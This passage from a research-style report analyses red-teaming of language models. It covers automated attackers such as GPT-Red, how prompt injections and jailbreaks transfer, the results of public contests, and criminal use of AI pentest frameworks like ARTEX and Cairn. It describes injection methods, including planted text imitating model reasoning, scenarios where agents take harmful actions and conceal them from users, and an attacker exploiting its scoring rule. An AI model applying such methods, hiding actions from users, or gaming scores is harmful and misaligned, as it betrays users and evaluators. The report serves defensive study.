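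Such strings now seem less useful. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *GPT-Red*, a paper on an attack model that OpenAI trained, that attacks from this family transfer poorly to new models or settings. They also tested transfer in their own system by training an early version against nine fixed models, then replaying the attacks that had worked on each model against the other eight. Some transferred and some didn't, because the attacker had learned to look for each target's particular weaknesses. Attacks from the full training run also worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones, so a learner whose home model is a year old will probably overestimate how well her prompts would work on a current one.

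Broad techniques carry over better than exact wording. One class of attack, in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, worked reliably on a wide range of models. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the system, reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained against them. Records of past attacks can also help with new targets. The automated attacker in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) stayed effective when all its experience came from other models, and against one open model it did better with experience from the closed GPT-4 Turbo than with experience from the target itself. Some attacks in Gray Swan's indirect-injection contest also worked on several models.

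An attack method can work on many models even if each one needs a new attack. Nasr and colleagues ran the same search program separately against several models, and it proposed attacks and used the results to improve them. With no added defence, it succeeded in every scenario against both the open Llama 3.3 70B and the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically after 14 and 13 queries respectively. Against GPT-5 Mini, also closed, it succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios and typically needed 58 queries. Being closed did not protect Gemini here, and the differences between developers' safety training mattered more.

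People who practise on open models presumably keep their methods in the same way, and lose only some of their favourite prompts. None of these experiments tested this by training people on an open model and then measuring them on a closed one. In the nearest case, an automated attacker, GPT-Red, practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. But the simulation closely mirrored the real system, and an outsider would rarely have such a good copy of a company's agent, although one is much easier to assemble if the company built the agent from open code and open-weight models.

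### People against attack models

If a model can attack other models better than people can, the public may gain less from training more people. Two comparisons, nine months apart, appear to give opposite results on whether models are better at it.

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. The work included an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants wrote prompt injections against agents without knowing which model they faced or whether it had a defence. On 29 scenarios that a search program also attempted, at least one participant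 succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios modelled on a 2025 injection contest, while people succeeded in 13 per cent.

| | Nasr and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human side | More than 500 contestants, counted as one team | Attacks by participants in an earlier contest |
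| Machine side | Search program with up to 800 queries per scenario | Attack model trained for the purpose, able to query the target |
| Target | Several models, with and without defences | GPT-5.1 |
| What the figure measures | Share of scenarios that anyone beat | Average attack success rate |
| People | 100% | 13% |
| Machine | 69% | 84% |

The human figures measure different things, because a large group can beat nearly every target even if its members usually fail. If each of 100 people had an independent 5 per cent chance against some target, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. The search program had only one run at each scenario, but it did well compared with individuals. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the program, which did better than the other two. Nasr and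 colleagues caution that people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The machines had also improved. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, a general model with no special training in attacks, roughly matched the human testers when it had to write a single attack without trying it first. It did much better once it could query the target and revise its attack, and GPT-Red did better still. So a trained attack model is now a far stronger tester than a typical contestant on a well-defined injection task. Wallace and colleagues add that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people overall, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss.

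GPT-Red also had less training on attacks that unfold over several turns, on attacks that use images and on jailbreaks. OpenAI has said that human testers will keep covering the first two, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), which also quotes an analyst at Georgetown University who considers human expertise critical. These gaps may close quickly, since OpenAI plans to train for them, but independent testing is likely to stay useful for longer. GPT-5.6 resisted GPT-Red in more than 96 per cent of attempts on the contest scenarios, but it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. It also resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 contest, apart from one that the judge had misgraded, but people had written those attacks for older models. Near-perfect scores against fixed attacks had also misled the inventors of the 12 defences. A more convincing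 test would let outsiders who had no part in training GPT-5.6 adapt their attacks to it, perhaps with attack models of their own.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so outside organisations can't use it. Few could afford to build their own, as training it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning that OpenAI uses to finish one of its main models. Human testing is slow, but many more organisations can afford it. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that seven expert testers worked for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 beat at least one model, so each success cost roughly $52. The prizes in the contest with 500 people also totalled about $20,000, not counting the cost of running it.

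People can also write simple programs to attack for them. On the practice platform Crucible, automated approaches solved challenges 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent, according to *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025). Only 3 to 5 per cent of users automated anything, and they were probably more skilled to begin with, so the gap overstates how much a script would help an average user. Still, a platform that bans scripts, as Gray Swan did in its 2025 rules, prevents its users from practising a skill that professional testers increasingly need.

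Some contributions to red teaming depend on who the tester is. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes sessions of about 45 minutes in which 20 people from stereotyped groups tried to draw harmful content about such groups from a model. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, but found the work mentally demanding and emotionally taxing. The study did not compare people with machines, but someone still has to decide which outputs count as harmful, and people targeted by a stereotype are well placed to do so.

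### How the wording of an exercise changes its results

Human and automated testers both start from instructions that somebody wrote. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier works, 38 on manual red teaming and 190 on automated methods. Some instructions defined each category of harm at length, while others simply asked the tester to make the AI behave badly.

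To find out how much this matters, they took instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and Gray Swan. A model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An attacking model then produced 100 attacks from each version, and the team ran every attack against five open-weight models. Of the resulting 22,500 simulated attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

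| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Attacks on a closed frontier model showed the same patterns but succeeded less often. The area of harm also affected success almost as much as the choice of target model did. A typical change of area shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model.

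Only the first row of the table comes from a true experiment. Feffer and colleagues set the area of harm and the level of detail, but length, examples and definitions were features of the five original texts, which also differ in other ways. A single model judged all the replies. No people took part, so the effects on human testers could be quite different.

Even with those limits, anyone who writes exercises for a platform should give every model the same instructions and publish them with the scores. If examples raise success from 14.4 to 21.7 per cent, a model tested without them would appear much safer only because its instructions were different. A model-neutral platform could unintentionally lose its neutrality this way. If the full instructions would be dangerous to publish, the operator can state their length, the harms they name and whether they include examples.

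How the instructions are written also affects what an exercise can find. With GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded of the open models that Feffer and colleagues describe, attacks succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only 5.3 per cent when they named a specific and obviously dangerous case. An exercise built only around such cases could therefore make a model look safer than it is. It would be better to combine broad and specific instructions, and to avoid treating a low score in one area as evidence about another.

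Examples are harder to judge, because learners need them but also copy them. A sensible compromise is to include them in early exercises and then set a target on which they don't work. The case for removing definitions is weaker, because human learners need to know what counts as success. The attacking model also refused to write attacks when its reasoning was switched on, so a definition of harm may have made it more cautious than it would make a person.

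Writers should also check winning entries. One of the automated attackers that Nasr and colleagues built learned to get high scores by exploiting the scoring rule, without exposing any real weakness in the defence. In their human contest, the automatic judge sometimes made mistakes, and people had to settle the appeals.

### Breaking a safeguard and causing harm

A successful jailbreak gets someone past a safeguard, but to do harm with it, they also need a correct answer that is hard to find elsewhere and the means to act on it. The pupils at the Baldwin School asked models for the code of a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. A pupil who got the code would still have to make it work and install it on another person's computer, and the exercise tested neither.

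Jailbreaks might also make a model's answers worse. Many make the model write in cipher or play a part, which could leave it less able to reason. Weak answers would then offer some protection even after safeguards failed. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested this with 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Most came from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, including participants in Anthropic's bug bounty and experts at the UK and US government institutes. The models kept their capabilities, so vendors shouldn't count on a skilled attacker getting poor answers. The result applies less clearly to beginners, whose jailbreaks may be cruder. It also concerns what a model can do, not what a person manages to do with its help. Measuring that would take a trial comparing people who had a jailbroken model with people who had only the ordinary model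 and a search engine.

Most success rates fall well short of that. Feffer and colleagues counted a reply as a success if the judge gave it at least 6 out of 10 for actionable compliance, and they pooled harms of very different severity. Wallace and colleagues were stricter when training GPT-Red on jailbreaks. They rejected any attack that already contained the forbidden material and only asked the model to translate or rearrange it, because the attacker would learn nothing new. Practice platforms could easily adopt the same rule.

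Breaking the safeguard comes much closer to causing harm in indirect prompt injection than in jailbreaking, because the agent carries out the harmful act itself. GPT-Red needed no further skill to change the vending machine's price once the agent had accepted its message. The attacker's main remaining problem is to reach a real agent with access to something valuable. A high score on injection exercises is therefore better evidence that someone can cause harm than a high score on jailbreaks, if the practice agent has tools and defences like those of agents in use.

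## What public competitions on hosted platforms have produced

In a public red-teaming competition, an operator runs AI systems on its own servers, invites anyone who meets the entry rules to attack them, and usually pays for attacks that work. Much of researchers' data on how people attack AI agents comes from these competitions. In 2025, Gray Swan held one called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Participants had to make agents with tools do something harmful, which is harder than making a chatbot say something harmful. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

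### The 2025 indirect-injection contest

Gray Swan designed 41 scenarios with the UK AISI and with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or controlling a house in 18 scenarios, worked on software in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in 8. Every scenario started partway through a conversation, and the participant could write in only one place, such as a product review that the agent was about to read. In one scenario, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the participant had to get the assistant to post a one-star review instead and tell the user that the five-star one was up.

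In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action, and a model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a threshold of 7. Thirty-two scenarios used both, seven used only the program and two used only the model.

Participants saw the models under random names that differed from person to person, so they couldn't easily tell one another which model was weakest. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than one from a contest in which everybody attacks a well-known model.

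Overall, 8,648 of the 271,588 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2 per cent. The sponsors' $40,000 prize pool works out to about $4.60 per success, or 15 cents per attempt. The seven expert testers in *Render Before Reading* cost about $52 per success, but they faced different targets, and the $4.60 excludes the cost of running the contest.

Participants succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the ranking is already partly out of date. A more lasting finding is that the developer mattered more than the model's general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on a hard science test, yet attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time. Across all the models, science scores correlated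 weakly with attack success (r = −0.31), and the correlation could easily have been due to chance.

The weaknesses were spread unevenly across scenarios, which the averages don't show. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. If every attempt had had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, about seven scenarios would have been expected to survive unbroken. In fact 24 did. Unless people concentrated their attempts on a few scenarios, Opus 4.5 must have been very hard to hijack in most of them and much easier in the other 13. A company choosing a model would learn more from a list of those 13 scenarios than from the average.

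The success rates also leave out hijackings that the user could have noticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply passed the second judge in about 53 per cent of those cases. Opus 4.5's reply passed in only about 24 per cent of such cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts, four times its official rate. Concealment matters most when the user could still undo the damage, for example by closing a garage door that the agent has opened. It matters less when the agent has emailed a confidential file to a stranger, because the user can't get the file back.

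### Which attacks transferred, and who found them

Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, while almost none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Someone who practises on an open-weight model will therefore find many attacks that fail against the strongest commercial models, and an attack that beats the strongest model puts nearly all the others at risk. Forty-four is a small sample, though, and some of those attacks may have transferred because their writers had already refined them on other models. Many attacks also failed when rerun on the model they had originally beaten.

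One participant wrote a whole family of 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the exchange as a simulation with its own controls. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each wrote another whole family that worked across several models.

Effort was even more concentrated. The 50 most active people made about 88 per cent of the attempts, averaging some 4,800 each, while the other 414 averaged about 80. The top 50 also had about 88 per cent of the successes, so the contest mostly measured what 50 people could do. Dziemian and colleagues took this as a sign that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. But if the same 50 people led on both measures, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, and their main advantage was persistence.

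The total of 8,648 is also a poor guide to how many separate weaknesses people found, because the organisers removed exact copies but not close variations. This matters to developers who want to train on the results. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a bigger collection may be the same attack repeated.

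### Why the results are an upper bound, and for whom

Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injected message. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their message, and they knew which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to find or guess details such as an email's identifier or a tool's name. Gray Swan also asked some vendors to switch off the filters they normally run in front of their models.

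Other features of the contest made attacks harder than they might be in reality. Each attacker had a single message and couldn't respond to the agent's actions. The attackers were also people, and Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reported that OpenAI's attack model GPT-Red has since far outperformed human testers on a copy of these scenarios. The 3.2 per cent is best read as a generous estimate of how often people like these participants would succeed with one message, and a stronger attacker could succeed more often.

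Dziemian's summary for Gray Swan, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), warned that even a 0.5 per cent attack success rate is serious because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. That overstates the danger somewhat, since nearly all of those inputs are ordinary emails and web pages, and the rate applies only to attacks by people who have prepared for a particular agent. It is more worrying that, as he also observed, successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of ways to break in.

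### Contests that tested defences

Developers learned from Gray Swan's contest which models were weak, but little about which protections to add. Two earlier contests tested protections directly, but on models that are now obsolete.

At SaTML 2024, an academic conference on trustworthy machine learning, researchers led by ETH Zurich asked teams to hide a secret string in a chatbot's instructions and then to extract other teams' secrets. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that 163 teams registered. Teams could protect GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 with extra instructions, a program that edited the chatbot's replies, and a second model that also edited them. The organisers rejected defences that made the chatbot useless for ordinary questions, and attackers broke each of the remaining 44 at least once.

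Only 4 per cent of the 137,063 attack conversations succeeded, and longer ones succeeded more often. Attackers sent four or more messages in 15 per cent of the successful conversations and about 6 per cent of the others. Gray Swan's single-message contest could not have shown this pattern. Two of the three teams that won prizes for defence also won prizes for attack, which fits the idea that practice in one helps with the other, though the sample is tiny. Several teams correctly guessed that their rivals' defences would resemble their own.

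Microsoft ran LLMail-Inject, one of four official competitions at the following year's conference, to improve defences against indirect injection and raise awareness of it. Participants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message of its own. According to *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 people made 461,640 attempts in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Unlike Gray Swan's participants, they couldn't see the assistant's reply, and they had to get past filters.

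The organisers recorded the point at which each attack failed. In the first phase, participants sent about 371,000 emails, of which the assistant retrieved 362,000. Some 180,000 of those escaped detection, but the assistant tried to send a message in response to only 7,200 of them. It got both the address and the content right for about 3,000, or less than 1 per cent of all emails sent. The 183,000 emails that the filters caught were more effective, and 21,400 of them (about 12 per cent) would have worked. Emails that could control the assistant were apparently also easier to detect.

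Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted how many attempts a team made before its first success. The average was 89 against a classifier that examined only the text, and 506 against a language model that Microsoft had instructed to look for injections. Combining defences helped most. In the scenario that required attackers to extract a figure from another email, 60 per cent of the teams that attempted it against GPT-4o-mini beat the text classifier, but only 17 per cent beat all the defences together. Microsoft then strengthened the defences and invited people to try again, and nobody beat the full set on GPT-4o-mini. Because Microsoft had changed several defences at once, Abdelnabi and colleagues could not determine which change was responsible.

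The two target models are long out of date, but the attacks remained useful. When the researchers replayed them on models that hadn't been in the contest, they worked 58 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and 23 per cent on GPT-5. Meta's SecAlign, which was specially trained to resist injections, had failed less than 5 per cent of the time on older tests but failed 32 per cent of the time on these. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 a summary of the techniques and had it write 500 new attacks, of which 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. A collection of human attacks can therefore help people produce new ones, for testing or misuse, even after developers have dealt with the originals.

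### Exercises for the general public

The best-known public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where visitors attacked chatbots from several companies. About 2,500 people took part, according to Stormrae (2026), a cryptocurrency company that runs its own contests. At the 2024 conference, participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, looking for behaviour that its documentation did not describe. Anyone can download OLMo, so participants could keep testing exactly the same model at home, which was not possible with the commercial chatbots used in 2023.

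In September and October 2024, the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an online exercise with NIST, a US government agency. It was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel planner invent facts, and a film guide reveal spoilers. Such mild goals make it much safer to admit the public, because participants who succeed obtain nothing dangerous.

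Humane Intelligence chose testers for a second exercise from the 30 highest scorers. They met at a security conference in October 2024 and attacked office software that four companies had volunteered. In a third exercise, held with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, people from nine countries looked for cultural bias in nine languages. Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises find harms that a company's own testers miss, because those testers are too alike and rely on categories of harm that are too general. This is plausible, especially for bias in languages that the developers don't speak. But several of these researchers helped to organise the exercises, and their paper gives no success rates and no comparison with professional testers.

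A public competition can attract many people who each do little testing. In March 2026 Stormrae announced that 14,959 people had tried to persuade an AI agent to release a pot of cryptocurrency, which it called a record for public red teaming. They sent 64,526 messages, or about four each, and five people succeeded. Gray Swan's 464 participants averaged 585 attempts each. Stormrae's players had to buy credits to play, and 70 per cent of that money went into the pot. Having to pay probably discourages the patient trial and error that succeeded elsewhere.

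### Why success rates from different contests don't compare

Gray Swan had run a larger contest in the spring of 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 anonymous agents. Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming* reports 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes. The table compares this contest with the others that counted both attempts and successes.

| Contest | Who attacked | Attempts | Successes | Rate | Conditions |
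|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML, 2024 | 65 teams | 137,063 | 5,461 | 4.0% | Chatbots with a secret and defences by other teams |
| LLMail-Inject, phase 1, 2024–25 | 621 people | 370,724 | About 3,000 | 0.8% | Email assistant with known defences, replies hidden |
| Gray Swan, agents, spring 2025 | Nearly 2,000 people | 1.8 million | 62,000 | 3.4% | 22 anonymous agents |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection, 2025 | 464 people | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% | 13 models, some vendors' filters off |
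| Stormrae, 2026 | 14,959 people | 64,526 | 5 | 0.008% | One agent, participants paid to play |

Attack success rates depend on the task, the defences, the attackers and what the attackers do after they succeed. A team that keeps reusing a working attack raises the rate without finding anything new. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that Stormrae's agent was 400 times as secure as those in Gray Swan's indirect-injection contest.

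RedTeam Arena, the open-source platform that LMSYS launched in 2024 with a community of jailbreakers, dealt with part of this problem. Its operators treated each round of Bad Words as a match between a player and a combination of a model and a forbidden word. LMSYS gave each player a strength p, each model a resistance m and each word a difficulty w, and estimated the player's chance of winning as

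eᵖ / (eᵖ + eᵐ⁺ʷ).

A player with a strength of 1 who faces a model and a word that each score 0.5 has an even chance of succeeding. If the model's resistance is 1.5 instead, the chance falls to 27 per cent. After each round the platform adjusts all three scores, so a model doesn't look weak just because experts attacked it or because it was tested on easy words. The method also needs far less data than rating every combination separately. With 20 models and 100 words, there are 2,000 combinations but only 120 model and word scores to estimate.

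The formula assumes that a player is equally good against every model. Dziemian and colleagues found that different techniques worked best against different kinds of agent, so a single rating per player would be too simple for their contest. Still, such a rating would have helped separate the strength of the models from the skill of the 50 people who did most of the attacking.

RedTeam Arena was also unusual in that anyone could propose a new game or change the code, and LMSYS did not consider an easily persuaded model worse, since some users want a model that does as it is told. A company that sells security products would be unlikely to take that view. Thousands of people played, but a game about rude words gives players little practice in attacking agents.

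### Gray Swan's Arena from 2024 to the relaunch

Gray Swan is now the most prominent operator of such contests. Its first, in September and October 2024, had 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes. Chief executive Matt Fredrikson recalled in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that participants often jailbroke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever participants could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

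The contests soon gained official backing. Gray Swan (2025) announced that the spring 2025 contest would carry the UK AISI's name and that the institute's US counterpart would join as a judge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also supported the contest, and the prizes reached about $171,800. Gray Swan set aside $5,000 of this for beginners, with $100 for each of the first 50 to succeed, and offered the ten people with the most successes a faster route to job interviews at the company and the UK AISI. It also paid for examples of agents refusing harmless requests, which discourages developers from making a model look secure by having it refuse everything. At the end of 2025, Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* offered $100,000 for using coding agents to break into practice networks.

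Gray Swan relaunched the platform on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest yet, on indirect injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. Fredrikson told Kahn that the public Arena offers only models with their guardrails on. Developers can have models without guardrails tested in private arenas, where Gray Swan vets participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. The relaunched site also has beginners' challenges that stay open between contests, training certificates, and a way for the best participants to get paid work testing real systems.

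Fredrikson explained the beginners' path by saying that fewer people are now able and willing to test the leading models. When the targets were chatbots, a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking them could top the rankings. Attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge, because the attacker has to understand what the agent reads and which tools it has. The Arena's chat channel still has about 15,000 members, but he said the community would have shrunk without a lot of work by the company. He also thought an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

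The turnout figures don't settle whether Fredrikson is right. Participation fell from nearly 2,000 in the spring of 2025 to 464 in the indirect-injection contest, but the prize money was about $86 per participant in both contests. The smaller prize pool may therefore explain the drop just as well as a shortage of skill does. At the same rate, the new contest's $300,000 would attract about 3,500 people, so a much smaller turnout would support his account. The concentration of effort among 50 people already suggests that the number of serious testers is far below 15,000, let alone the "23,000+" that Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises to developers.

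Other security companies are competing for the same people. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos*, a $100,000 game about attacks on AI agents, ran from 31 August to 29 September 2026.

### What hosting made possible and what sponsors gained

Gray Swan's indirect-injection contest would have been very hard to run as open software. Each participant would have needed accounts with several competing developers and would have paid for thousands of requests. An individual customer normally couldn't get a vendor to turn off its filters, as Gray Swan did for the test. The models' names can be hidden from participants only if someone else controls the connection to the models. A sponsor is also unlikely to pay prizes for results that strangers produce on their own computers.

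Hosted contests also gave governments a source of new attacks that they could not easily build alone. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that the US government's centre for AI testing took part in the research because fixed tests go out of date as attackers change their methods, so evaluators need people who invent new attacks against current models. The centre advised on the analysis and receives data from the contest. In March 2026, Dziemian promised quarterly updates, but a contest on the scale of the relaunch took seven months to arrive.

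The drawback is that the companies under test help to design the contest. Anthropic proposed the indirect-injection contest and advised on its design, and its models performed best. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. There is no sign that this distorted the ranking. The models' names were hidden, a program checked most of the harmful actions, and Amazon, which also helped with the scenarios, had one of the two models that failed most often when Gray Swan reran the attacks. Gray Swan also tested models from Chinese developers that are not listed among the sponsors. But sponsors can still influence a contest by choosing what it tests. *Test Safety at Scale* offers developers challenges aimed at particular models and risks, and a company has little reason to pay for a public search for the failures that would embarrass it most.

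Gray Swan has interests of its own. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced that the company raised $40 million from investors in May 2026. According to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, it uses attacks from the Arena to train Shade, its automated attacker, and Cygnal, its software for blocking attacks, and it sells to the developers whose models it ranks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Forbes also interviewed Cameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer who had entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, less than $10 per challenge. He began for fun, and many participants presumably value the practice more than the money. But the most useful product of their work, the attacks that beat the strongest models, goes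 to those models' developers, two government institutes and Gray Swan. The public got 95 attacks on Qwen that didn't work on any closed model.

Hosting doesn't require such an arrangement. The organisers of the SaTML contest and LLMail-Inject also ran the targets on their own systems, but afterwards they released the code and the attacks, so participants could rebuild the contests at home. This carried little risk, partly because the targets were small or ageing models, less current than those in the other contests.

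## What records of real attacks show about misuse

Records of real attacks come from AI companies that report misuse of their own models, security firms that investigate break-ins, and government agencies that hear from victims. By late 2026, all three had provided strong evidence that criminals and government hackers adopt openly released security-testing tools, often within weeks. There was almost no evidence about people who learned to attack AI systems in a practice environment and then did harm.

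In most of the recorded cases, attackers used AI to help them break into ordinary computer networks rather than attacking the AI itself. Tools for breaking into company servers differ from practice environments in important ways, but they are the closest comparison with a public record of misuse.

### Testing tools in attackers' hands

Penetration testing means trying to break into a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 published on GitHub an open-source tool called ARTEX that automates this work. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that ARTEX relies on an AI model that the user connects, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and a team of agents plans and carries out the steps. Attackers were using ARTEX by August.

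The developer had intended ARTEX for authorised testing, and removed the code on 8 October after reports of abuse. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, adds that the developer denied any responsibility for crimes committed with it. By then other people had copies, and a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, remained available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) relays a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90 per cent) first appeared after the takedown. Researchers and honest testers run some of them, and news of the attacks probably also attracted curious people, but withdrawing the code didn't stop it from spreading.

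At least four large campaigns used ARTEX. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that a China-linked group targeted more than 200 organisations in less than two weeks, and that the security company CrowdStrike confirmed intrusions at nine of them. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes the other three. A Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX with Claude Code agents against three South Korean banks and exposed the data of about 67,000 people. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks, mostly carried out with ARTEX, on more than 90 organisations. Another China-linked group used ARTEX to reach the customers of a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise.

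Attackers have also adopted Cairn, an open-source framework that its developer describes as a general problem-solving engine. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to find it in use against real targets. Gambit Security, one of the other three, traced a campaign in which the attacker combined Cairn with two other open-source tools, compromised at least 27 companies and stole more than 600,000 card records. NorForge, also among the four, linked over 20 exposed Cairn panels to three criminal groups.

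In the campaign that Amazon investigated, the operator gave the agents a list of university addresses and told them to break in. The agents failed for nearly a day, then found a previously unknown flaw in an open-source medical imaging program. They were writing files to the server about 11 minutes after they started to map the program.

That discovery was unusual. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says such tools make attacks faster and more numerous without changing the techniques or the weaknesses involved. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar view in November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI would matter most for finding and exploiting software flaws. But the attacks it saw in the autumn relied mostly on simpler openings, such as default passwords and badly configured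 systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

The NCSC dates the rise in these attacks to September, and UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* notes that the rise coincided with the appearance of free tools such as ARTEX and Cairn. The timing suggests that the tools contributed, but capable open-weight models were also appearing. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that in June, the month before ARTEX was released, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. A framework like ARTEX can do little without a good model, so the dates can't show how much each contributed to the rise.

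### Counting hosted models, open-weight models and released tools

In September 2026 the British security think tank RUSI concluded in *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* that most documented criminal use of AI had so far involved closed models. The paper cites, among other cases, an OpenAI report on a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT. It also cites a Google report on criminals who prepared a mass attack exploiting an unknown software flaw, with code they had very probably developed with AI.

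Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and names six groups in its section on computer attacks, including Russian spies, affiliates of an extortion gang, and a French-speaking hacktivist working alone. Two of the six used public attack frameworks such as PentAGI. In contrast, *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026), from the autumn, reports on 25 Cairn operations that Unit 42, the research team of security company Palo Alto Networks, could sort by model. Thirteen used GLM and twelve used DeepSeek, both Chinese families of open-weight models.

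| Record | Cases | Models | Released testing or attack tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer-attack cases | 6 groups | Claude, or stolen access to it | 2 of 6 |
| Unit 42 on Cairn | 25 operations | GLM in 13, DeepSeek in 12 | All |
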